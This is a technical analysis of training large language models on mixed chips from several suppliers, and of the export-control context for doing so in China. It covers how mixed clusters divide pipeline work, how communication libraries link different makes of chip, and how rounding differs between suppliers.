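Old and new Nvidia chips in one cluster do not count as mixing under the definition, because they come from one supplier. Wang and colleagues note that suppliers' communication libraries can connect different generations of their own chips. The chips still run at different speeds, so engineers must divide the work unevenly. Dividing it is fairly easy when speed and memory increase in proportion. According to Meng and colleagues' figures, an A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed and memory of the older V100, so it can hold and process 2.5 times as many layers.

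Newer Nvidia chips do not follow that pattern. The H20 is far slower than the H100 but has more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. Export controls have made mixing such chips more likely in China, where a company that bought whatever Nvidia could sell at each stage may own A800s, H800s and H20s. Its chips would be unequal, but their libraries would be compatible. Huawei's customers can also have unequal chips. *ETH* (2026) tested methods for training on three versions of the Ascend 910B together.

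### Buying from several suppliers by choice

American developers also use several suppliers, although export controls do not stop them from buying Nvidia chips for data centres at home. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that public sources link both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Neither company says which chips trained which model.

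Companies have ordinary reasons to mix chips. Wang and colleagues mention lower cost, gradual upgrades and the wish not to depend on one supplier's factories. Customers who rent computing power may also be unable to get enough identical servers at one time. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025) adds that data centres have mixed hardware while they move from one generation of chips to the next. All of these reasons apply in China too, so a Chinese company with both Nvidia and Huawei chips might have bought some of each even without export controls.

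Better evidence of an effect would be a buyer that planned a uniform cluster, could not get enough chips and then ordered from another supplier. The size of the largest uniform cluster matters more than the number of suppliers. A company with 50,000 chips from each of three suppliers can train a very large model on any one supplier's chips, while the imaginary buyer has only two suppliers but not enough chips from either for its planned run.

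### How often developers mix chips in one run

Several Chinese companies say they can mix chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firms mixing different GPUs inside individual AI servers* reports that Baidu said in 2024 that it could combine different suppliers' GPUs for training, and that Alibaba had been working on a "one cloud, multiple chips" system since 2021. The article doesn't name any model trained this way or give a measured speed. Its headline is also doubtful, since the chips within one server are all alike.

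Officials have treated software that can train models on different suppliers' hardware as a research goal. Shantou Municipal Government's *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a list of tasks for strengthening computing power, sets a 2026 target for a platform that supports several kinds of hardware and hides the differences between them. The platform should train stably for at least 30 days on 10,000 chips. It could meet this target while running each job on only one kind of chip.

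Records of finished models show few possible cases of mixing. Ríos and colleagues point to two in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI: Amazon's Nova Pro, which used Trainium and Nvidia chips, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used Ascend and Nvidia chips. They do not say whether the chips worked on the same run or on separate stages. Baidu released ERNIE 3.0 Titan in 2021, before the first American chip rule, so that rule cannot explain its choice of hardware. DeepSeek reportedly used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for its V4 model, but the reports do not establish whether they worked on the same run either.

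Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) describes a growing number of laboratories now moving earlier phases of training to Chinese chips. But "Chinese chips" can mean one supplier or several. According to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), Z.ai uses only Chinese-made chips at its new site. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển* reports that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but does not name the supplier. This is substitution on a very large scale if the accelerators came from one supplier, but it could be the clearest case of mixing so far if they came from several.

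None of these sources identifies a frontier model known to have been trained in a single run on chips from two suppliers. True mixing is therefore probably rare at that scale, but developers disclose so little that some cases could have gone unnoticed. Ríos and colleagues examined about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 per cent of them. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only notable laboratory whose own documents recorded using Ascend chips.

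Their method could also miss mixing. The program searched each model's description, code and paper for terms such as "CUDA", and could stop once it found strong evidence for one supplier. A mention of CUDA may also mean only that the finished model runs on Nvidia chips. Closed models are also hard to check, because Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of them.

Researchers sometimes have to infer a data centre's hardware from outside the building. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a large Alibaba data centre in northern China uses Nvidia H20s. It calculates the site's computing power from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and the efficiency of the chips. Researchers can use such methods to estimate a site's rough size, but cannot tell from them whether chips from two suppliers are working on the same AI model.

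## Dividing one training run among unequal chips

A developer that combines two suppliers' chips in one run must decide how much of the model each type will process. Most published systems use only one supplier's chips within each pipeline stage, so that no all-reduce has to run across both types. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, chose this arrangement because they expected all-reduces across both types to cause unpredictable delays. The developer must still match each stage's work to the speed of its chips without exceeding their memory.

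### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

Every microbatch passes through all the stages in turn. Once the pipeline is full, microbatches leave it at regular intervals, and the interval equals the time that the slowest stage needs. Faster stages finish early and wait. Planning software commonly estimates the length of a step as:

step time = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₚ) + (*m* − 1) × *t*ₘₐₓ + *s*

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₚ are the times the *p* stages need for one microbatch, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and the transfer to the next stage. The longest of them is *t*ₘₐₓ, *m* is the number of microbatches, and *s* is the time for summing gradients at the end. The first microbatch takes the sum of the stage times, and each later one adds *t*ₘₐₓ.

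With two stages of 10 milliseconds each and 32 microbatches, a step takes 20 + 31 × 10 = 330 milliseconds, leaving out *s*. If the engineers replace one stage's chips with chips twice as fast and change nothing else, the step takes 15 + 31 × 10 = 325 milliseconds, a saving of only 1.5 per cent. To gain more from the faster chips, the engineers must give them more layers.

The formula is only approximate. In *Poseidon*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that its estimates differed from measured times by a factor of up to 1.32, partly because it leaves out transfers that happen while the chips are computing. Their system represents every operation and its dependencies as a graph and uses the length of the longest path as its estimate of the step time.

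### Two chips with opposite strengths

Tang and colleagues, who call their system H2, mention two chips that are hard to combine. One performs 182 trillion operations per second (182 teraflops) and has 96 gigabytes of memory, while the other performs 512 teraflops but has only 32 gigabytes. Their combined peak is 694 teraflops.

Suppose an engineer splits a model with many identical layers between one chip of each type. If the fast chip gets a fraction *x* of the layers, the pair's speed is the smaller of 512 ÷ *x* and 182 ÷ (1 − *x*).

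| Split of layers | Share on the fast chip | Speed of the pair | Share of 694 teraflops | Largest job that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 364 teraflops | 52% | 64 GB |
| By speed | 74% | 694 teraflops | 100% | 43 GB |
| By memory | 25% | 243 teraflops | 35% | 128 GB |

Splitting the layers equally leaves the fast chip idle almost two-thirds of the time. Splitting them by speed keeps both chips busy, but it puts 74 per cent of the layers on the fast chip, which has only 25 per cent of the memory. The pair can then train only models that need 43 gigabytes or less. Splitting the layers by memory fits the largest model but is the slowest of the three methods.

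For a job of up to 32 gigabytes, the fast chip alone would reach 512 teraflops, which is faster than either the equal split or the split by memory. A job of 80 gigabytes does not fit on the fast chip. The slow chip alone would run it at 182 teraflops, while the pair would reach 303 with 40 per cent of the layers on the fast chip, the most that fits in its memory. Neither chip can run a job larger than 96 gigabytes by itself.

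These figures assume that memory use is proportional to the number of layers, that transfers take no time and that there are enough microbatches to make the time spent filling the pipeline negligible. They also assume that each chip reaches its peak speed, which is the least realistic assumption. In tests by Tang and colleagues on a model of 100 billion parameters, 256 chips of the 96-gigabyte type processed 136.9 tokens per chip per second, and 256 of a fast 32-gigabyte type processed 99.5. At six operations per parameter for each token, those speeds are about 82 and 60 teraflops per chip. If the fast type is the 512-teraflop chip, as its specifications suggest, it reached only 12 per cent of its peak, while the nominally slower chip reached 45 per cent. Planners therefore need to measure each chip's speed on the model they intend to train.

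Engineers can relax the memory limit with recomputation, in which a chip discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculates them again for the backward pass instead of storing them. This adds about a third to the chip's arithmetic. In the 80-gigabyte job, recomputation would lower the fast chip's useful peak from 512 to 384 teraflops. If it also halved the memory needed per layer, that chip could hold its full share of the layers, and the pair would reach 566 teraflops instead of 303. MemX, a planner built by Meng and colleagues, manages this tradeoff by using recomputation only on chips with little memory.

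One test divided a 32-layer model between two suppliers' chips according to their speed. The 32-gigabyte chip received 21 layers and ran out of memory. With only 8 layers it ran, but was idle for about 59 per cent of each cycle while the other chip processed the other 24.

Meng and colleagues' figure of 35 per cent of the combined speed for this pair is probably too low. They say the slower stage was always busy, at 86 teraflops, and the other worked 41 per cent of the time at 70. Together the two would average about 115 teraflops, or 57 per chip. The joint speed of 55 teraflops they report may therefore be an average per chip, a unit they use elsewhere in the paper. If so, the pair kept about 70 per cent of its combined speed, which would be above the 53 per cent the imaginary buyer's joined cluster needs to beat its faster chips working alone.

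### How H2 plans a run

H2, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes tools that pass data between chips from different suppliers and check that the chips' arithmetic agrees. Its method of dividing the work is largely separate from these tools.

1. Measurement: the software times one layer on each type of chip, for the forward pass, backward pass, recomputation and parameter update, and records the memory used.
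2. Stages: each pipeline stage contains only one type of chip. Types with more memory take the earlier stages, because an early stage starts several microbatches before the first one returns for its backward pass and must store intermediate results for all of them.
3. Parallelism within each type: the software chooses how many chips share each layer. All types work on the same number of copies of the model. With four copies, 256 chips form 16 stages if four chips share each layer, or 8 stages if eight do.
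4. Layers: the software first distributes the layers so that all types would finish together. It then moves layers away from any chip whose memory would overflow, and it can switch recomputation on for one type and off for another.
5. Search: it repeats steps 3 and 4 for many combinations, estimates the step time of each and keeps the fastest.

In a small example, Tang and colleagues split 18 layers between 16 chips of one type and 4 of another. The 16 chips form the first two stages, with 8 and 6 layers, and the 4 chips form the last stage, with 4 layers. Only the first stage uses recomputation.

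The search took only 5.5 seconds for 1,024 chips of four types because it considers a limited set of plans. For example, the number of chips sharing a layer must be a power of two, and stages with the same type of chip normally receive equal numbers of layers. Such restrictions can exclude the best plan. Chen and colleagues tested two other planners, Metis and HexiScale, on 32 Huawei processors of two versions, and compared their plans with the best one from an exhaustive search. Metis's plans took up to 1.91 times as long as the best plan, and HexiScale's took up to 1.47 times as long.

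A planner may also deliberately choose a slower plan. MemX considers balanced memory use as well as speed, because a chip whose memory is almost full can crash a long run when its memory use briefly rises. On six Nvidia chips of two generations, MemX chose a plan that took 10.1 seconds per step, although the fastest measured plan took 9.2.

When Tang and colleagues replaced H2's uneven division of work with a uniform pipeline on 1,408 chips of two types, each training step took 26 per cent longer. Replacing the direct connection between suppliers' chips with a slower route through the servers' CPUs added only 10 per cent.

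### The test on 1,024 chips

In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues used four unnamed types of chip, labelled A to D, to train a model with 100 billion parameters and 96 layers. They first ran each type alone, using 256 chips and batches of 2 million tokens.

| Chip | Memory | Peak speed compared with an A100 | Tokens per chip per second, alone | Measure taken to save memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
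| A | 96 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 136.9 | None |
| B | 64 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 143.7 | Recomputation |
| C | 32 GB | Less than 0.5 times | 46.2 | Recomputation |
| D | 32 GB | 1.5 to 2 times | 99.5 | Moving data to CPU memory |

The separate speeds of the four uniform clusters added up to about 109,000 tokens per second. Tang and colleagues then joined all 1,024 chips into one cluster and compared its speed with this sum. The mixed cluster reached 104.29 per cent of the sum, or about 114,000 tokens per second, with 8 million tokens per batch, and 77.45 per cent with 2 million. A cluster of 768 chips, without type D, reached 109.03 per cent with 6 million tokens per batch and 89.56 per cent with 2 million.

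The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 16.37 per cent over uniform training. None of the four results above matches that figure, so it must come from a run that combined only types A and B, on 1,408 or 2,432 chips. Like the other results, it compares the mixed cluster with the combined throughput of the same chips in separate uniform clusters. That comparison is useful to a buyer who already owns a mix of chips, but a buyer who could order any chip would do better with type B alone. At the per-chip speed measured on 256 chips, 1,024 type B chips would process about 147,000 tokens per second, 29 per cent more than the mixed cluster.

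A mixed cluster can train faster than the combined speed of its chips in separate uniform clusters, because in a uniform cluster one type of chip must do every part of the job, including parts that suit it badly. Type B alone had to use recomputation to save memory. In the mixed cluster, type A took the early stages, which need the most memory, so type B could work without recomputing. If that made type B a third faster, the combined speed of 384 type A and 1,024 type B chips would rise by about a quarter, so a gain of 16 per cent is plausible.

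It is less clear how much of the gain comes from mixing. Each uniform cluster had to fit the whole model into 256 chips with a total of 8 to 25 terabytes of memory, while the mixed cluster had 1,024 chips and about 57 terabytes for the same model. A uniform cluster of 1,024 type B chips would also have had more room and might have needed less recomputation, but the paper reports no such run. The comparison also favors uniform clusters in one respect, because it assumes they would lose no efficiency as they grew.

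The result also depends on batch size. When 1,024 chips share the batch that 256 chips had before, each pipeline receives fewer microbatches and spends more of the step filling and emptying. With a batch of 2 million tokens, adding the 256 type D chips to the other 768 raised the speed by about 9,600 tokens per second, although the type D chips processed 25,500 on their own. A small batch would also make a uniform cluster less efficient, so mixing chips does not explain the whole drop to 77 per cent. A larger batch reduces the problem, but beyond some size the extra tokens in each step improve the model very little.

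### Results from other joined clusters

A year before H2, *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined 128 AMD chips with 640 chips of an unnamed make to train a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. In clusters of a single type, the AMD chips had reached 94 teraflops each and the others 48. At those speeds the combined cluster would have averaged 56 teraflops per chip, but it averaged 51. It still trained the model about 28 per cent faster than the 640 chips could without the AMD chips. Giving the two types unequal numbers of layers shortened each training step by 19 per cent compared with an equal split.

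The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 97.49 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and links it to the 768 chips. In the detailed results, that figure belongs to a different, 120-server cluster that combined AMD chips with a third make. These two makes had similar utilisation when used alone, 38.9 and 35.3 per cent.

Hu and colleagues' AMD and Nvidia system is more recent but much smaller, with eight Nvidia H200s in one server and eight AMD MI325Xs in another. They report that it reached 98.2 per cent of the Nvidia server's throughput on an 8-billion-parameter model and 94.4 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures must be per chip, since otherwise 16 chips would have trained more slowly than 8.

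| System | Chips | Suppliers or types | Speed as a share of the separate speeds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 768 | AMD and one unnamed | 92% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,024 | Four unnamed | 77% or 104%, depending on the batch |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 16 | AMD and Nvidia | About 98% and 99.5% |
| Meng and colleagues, 2026 | Small cluster | Two unnamed | 35%, or about 70% if the reported speed is per chip |

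The AMD and Nvidia test was an easy case because the two servers differed in speed by only 3 per cent on the larger model. Its layers could therefore be split almost evenly, with 15 on AMD and 17 on Nvidia. Even so, Hu and colleagues report that training often hung during development, and that a bad split could make the joined system slower than the slower server alone. The final version ran steadily for 500 steps, which is enough to measure speed but gives little evidence of how it would perform over several months.

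### Splitting the batch instead of the layers

Whole layers are coarse units for balancing work. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 divided into eight stages has five layers in each, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 per cent. Memory limits cause a larger imbalance. *ETH* reports tests of planners that move whole layers, run on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. On a model of 175 billion parameters, the slowest chip worked up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest. Without the memory limit, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.13.

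ETH builds several separate pipelines, each with a full copy of the model, and gives the faster ones more of the batch. If one of two pipelines is 1.5 times as fast as the other, it receives 60 of every 100 sequences. A larger share takes more time but no more memory, because the pipeline processes the sequences in microbatches of the same size. The ratio between the slowest and fastest chips stayed below 1.2 even when the mismatch between speed and memory was severe.

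The drawback is that different types of chip hold copies of the same layers and must sum their gradients at every step. Different versions of Ascend chips can do this through their supplier's library. Chips from two suppliers would need software like that of Wang and colleagues to run an all-reduce across both makes. H2 and the system that combines AMD and Nvidia chips avoid summing gradients across chip types by keeping each layer on one type.

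### From 1,000 chips to 100,000

H2's method could in principle extend to a much larger cluster. Engineers could design one mixed pipeline for about 1,000 chips and build 100 copies of it. Each layer would sit on the same type of chip in every copy, so gradient sums would still stay within one supplier's hardware. The connection between suppliers' chips need not be very fast. Xu and colleagues linked their two types of chip through Ethernet at 25 gigabits per second, an eighth of the speed of the links within each type.

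Batch size would be a more serious obstacle. H2's result of 104 per cent required about 2,000 sequences per step for 1,024 chips. At the same ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 200,000. DeepSeek's V3 model used a batch of roughly 15,000 sequences, based on *ETH*'s figure of at least 251 times the model's 61 layers. Divided among 100 copies of H2's cluster, that batch would give each about 150 sequences, less than a third of the number H2's cluster had when its speed fell to 77 per cent. A larger model would spread each copy over more chips and reduce the number of copies, but its longer pipelines would also need more microbatches to keep the chips busy. Uniform clusters of this size have the same difficulty, and no published test shows how much worse it is for mixed ones.

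Faults would also become more frequent, and the least reliable type of chip would determine how often the whole run stops. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 failures in 33 days across nine clusters with about 10,000 chips in total. One newly built cluster, with about a fifth of the chips, accounted for 31 of them. In a single pipeline, each of these failures would have interrupted the whole run. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every two hours.

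Li and colleagues avoided this by connecting the nine clusters loosely, as a split fleet working on one model rather than a mixed cluster. The model had 100 billion parameters. The chips' peak speeds ranged from about 220 to 512 teraflops, which suggests at least three types. Each cluster trained its own copy of the model for many steps, then sent the accumulated changes to a central server, which updated the shared model without waiting for the other clusters. A failure therefore stopped only one cluster.

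When clusters are loosely joined, a slow one sends updates that it calculated from an outdated version of the model. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a simple version of the method failed to train the model properly when the clusters' speeds differed, so Li and colleagues had to add a penalty for abnormal updates. They report that coordination took less than 6 per cent of each cluster's training time in the large run. That figure doesn't include any extra training data the model may have needed to reach the same quality.

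## Making different suppliers' chips communicate and agree

Chips from two suppliers can share a training run only if software can carry data between them and the chips get nearly the same results from the same arithmetic. Researchers have connected more than 1,000 chips from different suppliers, but most published tests of numerical agreement stop after a few hundred training steps.

### Why the suppliers' libraries are incompatible

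AMD built its communication library, RCCL, from a copy of Nvidia's NCCL code, and it keeps adding NCCL's new features. The two libraries have similar commands and structure, but they cannot exchange data. *HetCCL: Accelerating LLM Training with Heterogeneous GPUs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this to differences in the underlying software. Programs use different commands to reserve memory on Nvidia and AMD chips. Each supplier's compiler also turns the part of the library that runs on the chip into machine code that works only on that supplier's hardware.

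Some libraries, such as Microsoft's MSCCL++, support both suppliers' chips, but engineers must choose one supplier when they compile the program. The compiled program contains code only for that supplier's chips.

In NCCL and RCCL, code running on the chip also controls each transfer, so the chips at both ends need matching code. RDMA network cards do not have this limitation because they work with the same standard commands in any supplier's server.

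### Two routes between chips

Suppose that an Nvidia chip has finished its layers and must pass the results to another supplier's chip in a different server. The older route goes through the memory of the two host computers:

1. The sending server copies the data from the chip to the CPU's memory.
2. The network carries the data to the CPU's memory in the other server.
3. The receiving server copies the data to its own chip.

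Gloo, an open-source communication library, sends data between chips through the CPU's memory. It works with almost any chip because every supplier's software can copy data to and from that memory. But the copies pass over PCIe, the connection between chip and CPU, which is much slower than the chip's own memory. When Wang and colleagues timed transfers of 2 gigabytes, copying the data into and out of the CPU's memory took more than 3.8 times as long as two copies within the chips' memory.

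The direct route avoids the CPU's memory. On each server, the program reserves a buffer in the chip's memory and registers the buffer's address with the network card. One card then reads from the first chip, and the other writes to the second without needing information about who made the first. Kim and colleagues found that this required no changes to the suppliers' drivers or the data format.

H2's communication library, DiComm, offers both the direct route and the route through host memory. Tang and colleagues found that the direct route cut the delay by a factor of 9.9 on average compared with a host-memory route that used TCP. The factor ranged from 1.8 to 16, depending on message size.

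The slower route added only 10 per cent to the training step of H2's large model, and a rough calculation shows why. Each token's intermediate result in that model is 8,192 numbers, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes up about 67 megabytes at two bytes per number. If four chips share the transfer, each sends 17 megabytes, which takes less than 2 milliseconds at the 9.6 gigabytes per second that Tang and colleagues measured between two types of chip. A pipeline of 64 type B chips processes one sequence about every 450 milliseconds, so making the transfer ten times slower in both directions would add about 30 milliseconds, or 7 per cent.

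### How HetCCL adds numbers across suppliers

Passing results between pipeline stages only moves data, but an all-reduce must also add it up. Wang and colleagues designed their library, also called HetCCL, to do both. It supports chips from eight suppliers, and they tested it on Nvidia's A800 and on chips from three unnamed suppliers.

A program on the CPU controls HetCCL's transfers, but the data never enters the CPU's memory. The program has the chip copy the data into a send buffer in the chip's own memory, then has the network card send it. It splits large messages into 4-megabyte pieces so the chip can copy one piece while the card sends another. It also puts a placeholder in the chip's work queue to stop later operations from starting before the data arrives. This control adds some delay. The fixed delay per transfer was 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 for the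 suppliers' own libraries and 1.73 for Gloo.

HetCCL leaves the addition to each supplier's library. Newer chip makers often provide a communication library but no full platform for programming the chip, so outsiders would struggle to write an addition routine for every make. HetCCL groups chips of the same kind and uses the supplier's library within each group. Direct transfers connect the groups through the chips closest to the network cards.

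A supplier's library can add two numbers only if they are on different chips in the same group, so HetCCL must send incoming data to a chip that does not hold the group's own sum. In an all-reduce across two groups of four chips, for example, every chip starts with a list of two numbers, and chips a and b are closest to the network cards.

| Chip | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 10 | 5, 50 |
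| b | 2, 20 | 6, 60 |
| c | 3, 30 | 7, 70 |
| d | 4, 40 | 8, 80 |

At the end, all eight chips should hold the totals 36 and 360.

1. Each library adds up its own group's lists and splits the result between chips a and b. In group 1, chip a holds 10 and chip b holds 100. In group 2, chip a holds 26 and chip b holds 260.
2. Chip a in group 2 sends its 26 to chip b in group 1, which sends back its 100.
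3. Group 1's library adds the 10 on chip a to the 26 on chip b and gets 36. Group 2's library adds 100 and 260 and gets 360.
4. The groups send each other their totals.
5. Each library copies both totals to all the chips in its group.

Only two numbers cross the network in each direction, instead of the eight that would cross if every chip sent its whole list to the other group. This requires extra work inside each group. HetCCL's all-reduce reached at most 70.8 per cent of the bandwidth that the slower supplier's library achieved on its own chips. When Wang and colleagues divided 32 identical Nvidia chips into two groups, HetCCL's all-reduce reached 59.1 per cent of NCCL's bandwidth, so much of the loss comes from the method rather than from mismatched hardware. Operations that only move data lost far less. In the same test, an all-gather, which gives every chip a copy of all the others'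 data, reached 97.4 per cent.

Kim and colleagues avoided much of this loss by compiling the communication code separately for Nvidia and AMD and loading the right version on each server. Their all-reduce ran about as fast as the slower of the two suppliers' libraries. But this method requires low-level programming tools for every chip, and some newer suppliers do not offer them.

Buyers can use FlagOS's *FlagCX*, an open-source library for communication between different makes of chip, instead of writing such software themselves. It works with PyTorch and comes with instructions for training on mixed hardware.

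### Why training speeds up much less than communication

Wang and colleagues report in their summary that HetCCL has 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo. In their detailed results, they report a gain of more than six times in transfers between Nvidia chips and another supplier's, and they do not explain the higher figure. They report that HetCCL reached up to 91.4 per cent of the slowest supplier's hardware bandwidth. In training, however, it shortened each step by only 9.1 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 16.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one.

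The gain in training is smaller because faster communication shortens only the time that chips spend waiting for data. If they wait for a fraction *f* of each step and transfers become *k* times as fast, then:

reduction in step time = *f* × (1 − 1/*k*)

For the larger model, the step became 16.9 per cent shorter. If transfers were 17 times as fast, they had taken up about 18 per cent of the original step (*f*), and if they were only six times as fast, about 20 per cent. Even instant transfers would therefore have shortened the step by no more than about a fifth.

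The tests were small, with the 3-billion-parameter model running on 24 chips and the 8-billion-parameter model on 48. Chips from different suppliers exchanged data only between pipeline stages, so the tests did not use all-reduce across suppliers, HetCCL's slowest operation.

Another test of the larger model included setups without a pipeline, in which both suppliers' chips had to sum gradients together. One Nvidia server paired with one from another supplier took 7.6 per cent longer per step than two Nvidia servers. Eight servers, half of them Nvidia's, had at most about 2.4 times the throughput of two Nvidia servers. The batch size stayed the same as the cluster grew, which probably limited the larger cluster's throughput, as in H2's tests.

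Kim and colleagues also summed gradients across eight Nvidia and eight AMD chips, training models of up to 3 billion parameters. Together, the 16 chips averaged about 90 per cent of the combined speed of the two groups running separately. This is good evidence that the method works, but 16 chips put little strain on a network.

Wang and colleagues expect HetCCL's advantage to grow with larger models and clusters, because communication will take up more of each training step. But when Tang and colleagues compared DiComm's two routes, the difference was smaller in large-scale training than in small tests. Both could be right, because the effect of scale depends on what the suppliers' chips exchange.

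Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between pipeline stages but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so this communication takes a smaller share of each training step. But summing gradients takes a larger share when more copies of the model split the same batch, because each chip has less computing to do and the number of gradients stays the same. Tests of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a few dozen chips cannot show how serious this becomes on thousands of chips, or how the network performs when many groups exchange data at once.

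### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after most operations. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, can represent 1 and 1.0078125 (1 + 1/128) but nothing in between. Suppose a chip has to add 1, 1/256 and 1/256, rounding to BF16 each time:

(1 + 1/256) + 1/256 = 1 + 1/256 = 1

1 + (1/256 + 1/256) = 1 + 1/128 = 1.0078125

In the first line, 1 + 1/256 lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the rounding rule gives 1. The second addition rounds to 1 in the same way, so neither small number affects the result. In the second line, the small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the result.

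A chip divides a long sum among thousands of small circuits, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, a training run can therefore be perfectly repeatable on one GPU model but give different results on another. This also happens among one supplier's chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites differences between the matrix units of four Nvidia designs.

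Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. With the suppliers' own libraries, about 95 per cent of the 15,552 results differed. Fixing the order in which the program added up blocks of the matrix did not help, because the chips' built-in matrix instructions still added the numbers within each block differently. All the results matched when both chips added the numbers one at a time in the same order, but training that way would be slower because it would not use those instructions.

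In a complete model with 8 billion parameters, fewer than one in ten output values were identical on the two chips. The model still gave exactly the same answer to 93.5 per cent of questions, though its answers averaged only 12.5 tokens. Differences have more time to build up in longer texts. Another model, which always wrote 1,024 tokens, produced identical texts only 34 per cent of the time.

In addition to these tests of finished models, Fuadi and colleagues studied distillation, a kind of training in which a small model learns to copy a larger model's outputs. They trained one small model on outputs from the AMD chip and another on outputs from the Nvidia chip, keeping all the random choices the same. The two models gave different answers to 431 of the roughly 14,000 questions on the MMLU test. This shows that differences in rounding can affect what a model learns, but not that either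 model is worse.

How engineers divide a mixed run affects where these differences appear. In a pipeline like H2's, each layer stays on one type of chip, so every copy of that layer uses the same arithmetic. When copies of a layer run on both types, the chips may round their parameter updates differently, and the copies could slowly drift apart. Kim and colleagues prevented this by having each chip update only its own portion of the parameters and then send the new values to the others.

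### What 300 training steps can show

H2 includes DiTorch, a version of the PyTorch interface for chips from several suppliers. A researcher adds one line to an existing program, and DiTorch passes each operation to the right supplier's software. DiTorch also has tools that compare the results of individual operations across chips, record real training data for debugging, and detect numbers too large for their format.

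Tang and colleagues then checked whether whole training runs agreed. They trained a model of 20 billion parameters for 300 steps on each of H2's four types of chip and on Nvidia A100s, using the same data. At every step they compared the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the correct text. The average difference had to be less than 1.5 per cent:

average difference = (1/300) × Σ |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| ÷ *y*ᵢ

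Here *y*ᵢ is the loss on the A100 at step *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the loss on the other chip. The losses on types A, B and C differed from the A100's by 0.39, 0.48 and 0.58 per cent. Type D's differed by 1.22 per cent, about three times as much as type A's.

All four passed, but an average can hide brief failures. A chip that matched the A100 exactly except for eight steps with a loss 50 per cent too high would score 1.33 per cent and also pass. Tang and colleagues do not report how much two runs on A100s would differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the chips. They list a separate result for each chip type, but for the mixed cluster of 1,024 chips they give speeds and no loss.

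Two tests did measure the loss on joined chips:

| Test | Hardware | Model | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Four types, each compared with the A100 | 20 billion parameters | 300 | Average difference of 0.39 to 1.22% |
| Hu and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia joined | 7 and 8 billion | 500 | Loss curves closely overlap |
| Kim and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia joined | 1 billion | 1,000 | Final losses within 0.7% |

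Kim and colleagues argue that 0.7 per cent is within the rounding error of BF16. That comparison is weak because it uses the rounding error of a single number, but the loss is an average over many tokens, so it should vary much less.

These tests would probably catch a serious fault, such as a broken operation or gradients that never reach half the chips. They are much less informative about a months-long run. Tang and colleagues note that training a large model often takes millions of steps, and 300 steps are 0.03 per cent of one million. The loss also falls steeply in the first few hundred steps on any working system, which makes small differences harder to see. A slight bias in one supplier's arithmetic might affect the model only after many thousands of updates.

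Some numerical problems also depend on how large the values inside a model become. FP16, another 16-bit format, cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Fuadi and colleagues tested one finished model that produced values of about 120,000, so it failed in FP16. A short test early in training could miss such a problem if the values had not yet grown that large.

### Why faults are harder to trace

Tracing a fault can require several companies even when all the chips are Nvidia's, as the slow start of Lablup's B200 cluster showed. In a mixed cluster, the fault may lie in either supplier's system or in the software that joins them.

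The clearest documented case is the AMD and Nvidia system that often hung during development. Hu and colleagues fixed it after extensive debugging, but they do not report the causes or how long the work took.

Hangs are difficult to trace because one missing message in an all-reduce may stop all the chips without any of them reporting an error. Nvidia's software may show only that its chips are waiting for the other supplier's chips, while the other supplier's software shows the reverse. HetCCL records transfers between different suppliers' chips in a format similar to NCCL's, which should help engineers find the missing message. But it relies only on whatever recovery features each supplier's library provides.

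Other faults only slow the cluster down. The servers in Tang and colleagues' tests had several network cards, and having each chip use the nearest one raised the transfer speed between types A and B from 5.5 to 9.6 gigabytes per second per chip. A poor choice of card would still deliver the right data, so engineers would notice it only if they knew what speed to expect. Kim and colleagues had to adjust RCCL's settings by hand because the defaults were too slow for their AMD servers. In a mixed run, poor settings for one supplier's chips can slow the other supplier's chips too.

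Wrong results are also harder to detect when a cluster mixes suppliers' chips. When engineers suspect that a chip is making errors, they can repeat its calculation on an identical chip with the same software and look for any difference. If the second chip comes from a different supplier, most results differ slightly even when both chips are working correctly. Engineers must either accept small differences, which may hide a real error, or compare each chip only with others of its own type.

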